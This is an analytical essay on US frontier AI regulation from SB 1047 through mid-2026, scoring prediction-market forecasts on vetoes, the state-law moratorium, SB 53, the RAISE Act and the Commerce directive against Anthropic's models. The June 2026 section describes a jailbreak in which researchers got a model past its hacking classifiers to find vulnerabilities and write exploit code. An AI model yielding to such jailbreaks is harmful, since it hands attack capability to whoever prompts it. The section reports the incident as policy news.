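Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10*, which quotes it. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The audits would have put it at level 3 had Newsom signed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, calls it "centrally a transparency bill", which would suggest level 2, but that description fits the protocols better than the audits.

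The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, after another round of amendments. Shortly before, thezvi wrote in *AI #78* that the outcome depended on Newsom, because California's legislature never overrides a veto, and that Newsom wasn't saying what he would do. Forecasters then had to predict what he would decide by the 30 September deadline.

The obvious starting point for a forecast was how often governors veto bills. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains that Newsom gets about a thousand bills each September, and that any he ignores become law. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion from late summer 2024, gives the base rate of vetoes as 15%. One participant explained the higher forecast by saying that Newsom wanted to be President, so he cared more than state legislators did about the views of national Democrats. Nancy Pelosi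 was among those who opposed the bill. A governor who signs a controversial bill also takes the blame alone. A participant who doubted the 50% figure replied that 15% might well be too low, but that the only evidence for a higher figure seemed to be the Manifold price.

Raising the probability of a veto from 15% to 50% takes fairly strong evidence. The odds have to rise from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 1, so the evidence must be about 5.7 times as likely before a veto as before a signature. Ambition and pressure from party leaders might justify that increase for the most heavily lobbied bill of the year, but nobody has a set of comparable cases to measure the ratio from.

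On 17 September Newsom said he had still not made up his mind, according to *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). He also worried publicly that month about the bill's "chilling effect". On 20 September, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law without one. Prices on related markets implied a similar chance of enactment, between 23% and 26%. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* records 519 traders and $554,000 in volume on a real-money contract that ran until 30 September in case the legislature overrode a veto.

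Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* resolved "no" the same day. The base rate alone would have scored 0.72, even odds 0.25 and the market price on 20 September 0.05. Traders therefore added a lot of information, most of it apparently from Newsom's own remarks. The estimates ranged from 15% to 77% although the bill's text was final by the end of August, and anyone forecasting in early September would have had little evidence to use. Knowing that the bill concerned AI would not have helped either, because MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* shows that he signed most of the AI bills that attracted less attention.

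### What the veto message was worth as a forecast

In his message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to basic functions of large models, even when they weren't used in high-risk settings. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work on new legislation with advisers including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

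Almost none of the bill's supporters believed the first objection. thezvi argued that a broader bill would have been even more likely to fail, and suggested that the real reasons were concern for the industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential hopes. He also rejected the second objection. People can put a capable model to any use once it is available, and nobody can take it back if the developer has released the weights, so he thought only rules for developers could prevent a catastrophe. He expected California to regulate particular uses instead, which he thought would burden ordinary businesses while doing nothing about the worst risks. The policy writer Dean Ball also worried about the burden, and pointed to state contractors who already had to document every use of generative AI.

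Two Manifold traders disagreed about whether Newsom's message called for the next bill to be stronger or weaker. They eventually agreed that he had asked for more coverage of small models and less coverage of harmless uses, which was compatible with almost any bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It regulates developers, as thezvi had wanted, and uses the same 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticized, but it leaves out the audits. Newsom followed through on his promise of new legislation, but his stated objections were a poor guide to what he would sign. On the day of the veto, another trader had predicted that "the people with real power" would get the next bill vetoed too.

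## 2025: federal withdrawal, state laws and the forecasts for Congress

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's SB 53, the first state safety law for frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. During the eleven months between, no American rule written for frontier developers was binding on them. Republicans in Congress tried twice in that period to stop the states from regulating AI and failed both times. Forecasters correctly expected Congress to pass almost nothing, but they were less accurate about what Trump's Commerce Department would do.

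### What Washington gave up

The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs and lowered the federal standing level from 2 to at most 1. It left only the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 and the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the AI Safety Institute. Even level 1 applies only if promises made to one administration still hold under the next.

Other federal policy in 2025 moved in the same direction. On the year-end *Scaling Laws* podcast (Chilson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute describes a shift from safety oversight towards speeding up the technology. The administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. Vice President Vance argued in Paris that America should lead in AI largely by deregulating, and in July the White House published a 28-page action plan that included deregulation among its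 aims. None of this changed the oversight level, which was already near its minimum.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Biden-era rule with controls on exporting model weights, is harder to code. The power to refuse an export licence looks like level 4, at least for exports. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but developers had until 15 May to comply. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the Commerce Department said just before that date that it would not enforce the rule. The federal peak for 2025 is therefore 4 only if the rule is coded from its effective date. Coding from the compliance date is better, because no developer ever had to apply for a licence under the rule.

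### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. The text, quoted in MacKenzie's *Tax Bill Preempting State AI Laws Passes House*, barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decisions". The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites the consumer group Public Citizen's count of at least 200 laws that the ban would have blocked. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

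The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is subject to the Byrd Rule, which excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions violate the rule. In mid-May, Fortune (2025) considered the ban unlikely to pass the Senate because of the rule.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, got round the rule by turning the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband grants. States that took the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) puts the grant programme at $42.45 billion, to which the bill would have added $500 million. The parliamentarian cleared this version in June but later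 asked the committee to clarify the wording.

By then the bigger problem was getting enough votes. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists opponents including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* names five Republican senators who had raised concerns, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or image. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws they were meant for.

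The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). She joined fellow Republican Susan Collins and two Democrats in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

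That margin overstates the opposition. The one vote against came from Thom Tillis, who was voting against every amendment on principle, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Thezvi also relays Chilson's claim that the result was lopsided because everyone wanted to save face once the moratorium was going to fail. If so, the vote shows that the moratorium lacked a majority but gives little indication of how far short it was. According to thezvi, the Republican opponents who mattered talked about big tech, children, copyright and bias against conservatives, and hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk, so the vote was not a vote for frontier safety rules either.

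### Forecasts of the moratorium

The moratorium's text kept changing while people were forecasting it. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* began as a simple question about the ten-year ban. When Cruz made the ban a funding condition, the market's creator ruled that a penalty would count only if it was harsh enough to work as a ban. He then specified that a loss of $500 million or less per state would not count, but $40 billion might. He was still revising the rules on 27 June, two days before the proposed moratorium was shortened from ten years to five.

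The forecasting site Good Judgment Open avoided most of this trouble with its question *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), which opened on 6 June and counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funding. Those criteria would still have applied after every later rewrite of the moratorium.

Traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by July 14, 2025?*, which resolved "no", argued mostly about the Byrd Rule. One said a "yes" bet was a bet that the Senate would in effect end the filibuster. Another thought Republicans were more likely to win over enough Democrats, but considered that unlikely too. The parliamentarian allowed the provision, but Republicans failed to unite behind it.

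A forecaster can allow for this by treating the two obstacles separately. If b is the chance of getting past the Byrd Rule, and v is the chance of then surviving the floor, the chance of passage is

P = bv

Suppose both probabilities are 30% (an invented figure). P starts at 9% and rises to 30% once the parliamentarian approves. Someone who had bet on "no" only because of the Byrd Rule should have become much less confident in late June, unless they had also noticed how many Republicans were objecting.

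The known probabilities are all very low, but none clearly dates from before 1 July, so none can be scored as a forecast of the vote. Good Judgment Open's crowd forecast was 3% and had not changed for a month, which probably means that the vote was already over. The last probability on Manifold's ten-year market was 1%. Metaculus opened a question only the day before the vote, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) gave a probability of 0.1% afterwards.

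### The second attempt and the December order

Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that wrote the original ban, promised to keep trying. By September the idea was under discussion again in Congress, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). On 20 November Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence authorization bill, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) reports, but that attempt also failed.

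Four days into that attempt, traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave preemption a 38% chance of becoming law before the current Congress ends. By 24 March 2026 the estimate had fallen to 24%. The failure of the defence bill route is the obvious explanation, but the market had six traders in November and 13 in March, so a single person could have caused most of the fall. Even 24% is high compared with the share of ordinary bills that become law, but the question isn't limited to one bill and counts any law, however narrow, that penalizes states for regulating AI.

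Trump then tried to stop state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December, as the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, had predicted in October. The order tells the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and tells the White House to draft a national framework for Congress. A state law stays in force until a court blocks it, so the order did not change the states' oversight level. The scale also has no number for an attempt to remove another body's oversight. The order belongs in the log with a note, because it could later lower the level.

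### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a possible model for other frontier AI rules because the law makes developers produce evidence about their own safety practices. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up similar to SB 53.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
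|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on a similar definition |
| Safety plans | Write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
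| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight level | 2 | 2 |

SB 53 also requires transparency reports on new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The penalties are small for companies of this size. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* puts California's maximum at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials stop a release. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's start date.

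The states' standing level for frontier developers was 0 until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, which raised it to 2. Coding by the date of signature would put the rise in September 2025 and miss the last three months of the gap after Trump revoked Biden's order. SB 53 is one state's law, so its reach is narrower than that of Biden's order, which applied to developers throughout the country. However, most leading American developers have their headquarters or large offices in California and will find the law hard to avoid.

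### Prices on the state laws

No known prediction market was specifically about SB 53. The closest is Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, on whether the state would enact any law mainly about AI safety. Manifold also had a question on a New York AI safety bill.

| Date in 2025 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 51% | 25% |
| 8 June | 47% | 24% |
| 13 September | 52% | 63% |

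New York's price jumped after its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, which makes sense because much of the uncertainty had been about whether the bill would reach the governor. California's price hardly moved, even though SB 53 cleared the legislature at almost the same time as the September reading. That price may have been out of date, since the Manifold market had only 17 traders by the time it resolved "yes" on 4 October.

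The price of 52% was too low for a bill on its way to the governor. Newsom vetoed about 15% of bills, so the base rate of signature was 85%. A forecast of 85% would have had a Brier score of 0.02, against 0.23 for the market. Traders may have been thinking of SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier, but there were good reasons to expect a different result. Before the signing, the Center for AI Safety pointed out that SB 53 required only transparency, followed the advice of Newsom's own working group and had Anthropic's endorsement. The center thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 than he had been to sign SB 1047, though it gave no percentage. As late as 18 September, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) still described his decision as a dilemma.

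MultiState (2025) predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would give Governor Kathy Hochul political cover to sign the RAISE Act. It noted that New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill already on her desk, so the two laws might converge. Hochul signed the bill about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, and the two laws did converge. The Axios report quoted on Manifold says that industry lobbyists got the bill moved closer to SB 53, while its sponsors secured stronger rules on reporting incidents. MultiState gave no percentage for its prediction, and the outcome is consistent with its explanation but doesn't prove that Newsom's signature influenced Hochul.

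The rewriting of the bill made the best market on it hard to resolve. Under the rules of Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, a weakened bill would still count but a "fundamentally different" one would not. In December the market's creator added that if the text were replaced almost word for word with SB 53, he would resolve the market as if the legislature had never approved the bill. Hochul then signed a version that, as the creator understood it, shared little with the original. He sold his own position, waited until January for the final text, and asked Claude and ChatGPT whether it was still the same bill. Both answered that it was, and the market resolved to "has become law" on 9 January. The last price for that answer was 90%. Hochul had already signed by then, so the remaining 10% was probably mostly doubt about how the creator would resolve the market.

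### One platform, two questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters about Congress and about the executive branch, with the same deadline at the end of 2025. The question about Congress, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, required a statute that explicitly mentions AI, specifically targets it and creates binding requirements. Executive orders, agency rules, general technology laws and research funding did not count.

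RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered AI chips, cloud computing and model weights. To count, new controls had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December and could not be limited to one country or company. The letter Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026 would not have met these conditions. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* and the final results show how each crowd forecast changed over time.

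| Date in 2025 | Federal AI law | New export controls |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Not known | 55% |
| 6 June | 1% | Not known |
| 31 July | Not known | 56% |
| 13 August | 1% | Not known |
| Early December | 1% | 10% |
| Final forecast | 1% | 5% |
| Outcome | Did not happen | Did not happen |

The answer to the question about Congress depended on one law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. In December 2025 it was the only enacted bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The platform's background text says that the act deals with the publication of content and does not directly regulate AI systems or their development. That reading is sensible, but the criteria alone leave room for doubt, because they accept a law that prohibits particular uses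 of AI, and making a fake nude of somebody in order to publish it is arguably such a use. Forecasters knew that the act would not count because the question named it in advance. Without that explanation, a careful forecaster who gave a 1% probability could have scored very badly on a technicality.

A similar Metaculus question, *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, stood at 5% in late January, with four forecasters, and was still at 5% after the moratorium vote. Both crowds' forecasts were below even the lower estimate from Laplace's rule, about 8% a year for a federal frontier safety statute. A President opposed to regulation and a Congress trying to preempt the states justified going below that estimate.

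Forecasts of congressional action depend partly on why Congress has done so little. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-hosts the podcast *Scaling Laws*, thinks its leaders were content with the status quo, whereas the common view is that Congress is too dysfunctional to act. Chilson agrees with Rozenshtein and cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that Congress acts when there is broad agreement on a problem. On the same podcast, Connecticut state senator James Maroney compares AI with children's privacy, where Congress still relies on a 1998 law even though nearly everyone has wanted a stronger one for years. If Maroney's comparison is the better one, public concern alone should barely change a forecast, but if Rozenshtein is right, the probability of legislation could rise quickly once party leaders change their minds.

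The export question looks like a much worse result for the crowd. A forecast of 56% scores 0.31 on an event that did not happen, while 1% scores 0.0001. But a forecaster who says 56% expects a poor score even when perfectly calibrated. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A well-calibrated forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.25 at 56% and 0.01 at 1%. Most of the gap between the two forecasts' actual scores therefore comes from the export question being harder to predict, and one outcome is not enough to show that 56% was a mistake.

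Even so, the crowd's forecast was arguably too high. When Commerce abandoned the diffusion framework in May, it promised a replacement "in the future" but gave no date. The crowd apparently took the promise seriously and stayed above 50% until at least the end of July. No replacement had appeared by late October. Traders on a smaller Manifold market, *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?*, had also expected more continuity. That market had only six traders and put the chance at 66% at one point, but it resolved "no" in August.

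The next formal change loosened the controls. On 13 January 2026, Commerce ended its presumption against sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began deciding licence applications case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

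## January to early July 2026: the return of government review before release

In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration went from loosening controls on AI chips to choosing which companies could use the newest American models. Congress passed no statute on the subject. The White House's main new policy for frontier developers, an executive order of 2 June, asked only for voluntary cooperation. The binding action came ten days later, in a private letter to one company. Forecasters had raised their estimates in May, when the White House was studying a system for vetting models, but their questions covered statutes and executive orders, not letters to companies.

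### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so that they could secure important software first.

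By 6 May the White House was studying an executive order on vetting new models. A trader's comment on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* cites a Bloomberg Law report that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must with new drugs. Mythos partly inspired the proposal, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

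Trump planned to sign a broad version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, and others in the technology industry. Officials had also argued for weeks about how restrictive the review should be and whether to make it compulsory. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

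The White House gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model will count as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, a gap that became important within weeks.

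Observers read the order very differently. Cameron saw a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial oversight. The White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The order's text gives that denial some support, since the order is only at level 1. Anyone who predicted from the May news that Trump would sign something about vetting was right, unless they also expected the order to bind developers.

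### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. The Commerce Department's letter requiring a licence for foreign users reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone.

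The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

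Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's side, although he no longer held his White House post. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

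Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, he said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that they didn't need to.

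Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including several older ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It said that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

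Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything in Sacks's or Kessler's remarks, but the company ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order. Officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities, but neither Sacks nor Kessler is on record as saying so.

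Anthropic objected to the process, not to the government having the power to block a model. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and he wanted the government to be able to stop deployments that posed unacceptable risks. The company wanted a statute with clear and fair procedures, but the government sent a letter without an explanation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar complaint, that the administration bypassed its own ten-day-old framework and used the fastest and least accountable instrument it had.

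The directive probably does not meet the test for an incident-driven response. The letter gave no specifics and Kessler described a general assessment of risk, although Amazon's report is the obvious trigger. Officials may also have already been acting against the models. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

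### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately impose a licence requirement on a company with immediate effect. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

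Commerce cited two sources of authority in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied the licence requirement to every foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

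It is harder to say whether letting somebody use a model exports anything. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

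Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument Commerce might make in response, that giving foreign developers access to a model may amount to handing over the technology. Those developers can copy the model's abilities by asking it a massive number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled programs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one. This seems right for foreigners in the United States, but it is less conclusive for users abroad.

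Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. He called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter put the licence requirement on the two models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers from them, so his argument fits it poorly.

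Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on it. The controls lasted 18 days, and a future directive could also have most of its effect before a judge ruled on it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June, Commerce exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. This let Anthropic restore the model to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about who else could have Mythos, so the government kept some say over who used the model after the legal requirement ended.

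In the letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and help with a shared voluntary industry standard.

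These promises cover much of what a level 3 statute would require, but they apply to only one company, and Lutnick named no penalty for breaking them. They count as level 1, although Anthropic has good reason to keep them because Commerce could send another letter. The federal level peaked at 5 in June, and the standing level was 1 before and after.

Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the directive as an export ban under international trade policy, in force from 12 June (*United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its source for the entry is Anthropic's own statement.

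*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post in which Lutnick presented the two weeks as close cooperation to "analyze and approve" Fable. The word "approve" is odd because the government's order of 2 June had disclaimed any power to require preclearance.

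### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict who could use GPT-5.6 at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

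Axios calls this the first time the US government has asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The official's remark about trying to get Anthropic to pause suggests that OpenAI may have been only the first to agree.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer. OpenAI said in its launch post that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. Altman made a narrower objection on X, writing that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government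 picking the customers".

He identified a weakness in the June framework. A safety test can in principle have a pass mark, but without criteria for trusted partners, nobody can tell whether officials chose the 20 companies for their security or for some other reason. The restriction was short, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026). Kessler's July testimony makes that description less convincing, because he publicly linked the voluntary framework to the threat of a compulsory measure. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's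 pathway. The request still belongs at level 1, because OpenAI would have broken no rule by refusing, but the log should include Kessler's answer beside it.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, and the company was still fighting the label in court in June. Rozenshtein considers the label legally dubious and contrasts it with the export directive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building.

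The label is mainly a decision about whom the Pentagon will buy from, and it did not require Anthropic to disclose, test or withdraw anything. The best argument for counting it as oversight is that the definition includes punishment. If officials used the label to make Anthropic change the terms on which it offers its models, they were trying to control the developer's conduct. But none of the five levels above zero covers the loss of a customer, even a very large one, so it is better to record the label in a note and leave the level unchanged.

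The label also affects how to read the June directive. Rozenshtein mentions the view that the directive was another step in a campaign to punish Anthropic, and notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against that view, since it suggests that officials were worried about model capabilities as well as about Anthropic. But Anthropic got a legal order rather than a request, and its poor relationship with the government may explain part of the difference.

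### Two questions about 2026

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* and Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* have quite different criteria, despite their similar titles.

| | Metaculus | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute or executive order | Bill signed into law |
| Content | At least one new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer, such as testing, incident reporting or access controls | A ban on creating or releasing certain systems, a limit on training or use, or required human oversight |
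| Must apply because of a model's general capability | Yes | No |
| Excluded | Rules on privacy, copyright or federal procurement | None listed |
| Closes | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Probability | 21% on 26 July | 28% on 14 May |

An executive order requiring audits of all frontier models would count for Metaculus's question but not for Polymarket's, while a statute restricting chatbots for children could count only for Polymarket's. The trader on Manifold mentions such a bill, the GUARD Act, which covers disclosures and age checks for chatbots and had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously. Polymarket's 28% would be high for a frontier safety statute, given the 8% to 20% that Laplace's rule suggests for 2026, but its question is much broader. Only about $98,000 had been traded, so the price may not have been very accurate.

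Manifold's market resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, so it shows how opinion moved in May. The trader's comment implies that the price rose from about 19% before the news of the vetting study to 31% soon after. By 9 May it had fallen to 26%. The Metaculus forecast in July was lower, at 21%, but it came from a different and much larger crowd of 820 people, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The Metaculus page lists the request to OpenAI as a factor that raised the probability and the "watered down" order as one that lowered it.

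The Metaculus probability combines two routes. If s is the chance of a qualifying statute and e the chance of a qualifying order, and the two are independent, then

P = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − e)

With s at 8%, the 26% in May implies that e was about 20%, and the 21% in July implies about 14%. By July, Trump had signed the awaited order and it contained no requirement, which would lower e. But in June the administration had also shown that it was willing to restrict models, and it could still sign a second order. Both were reasons for e not to fall further.

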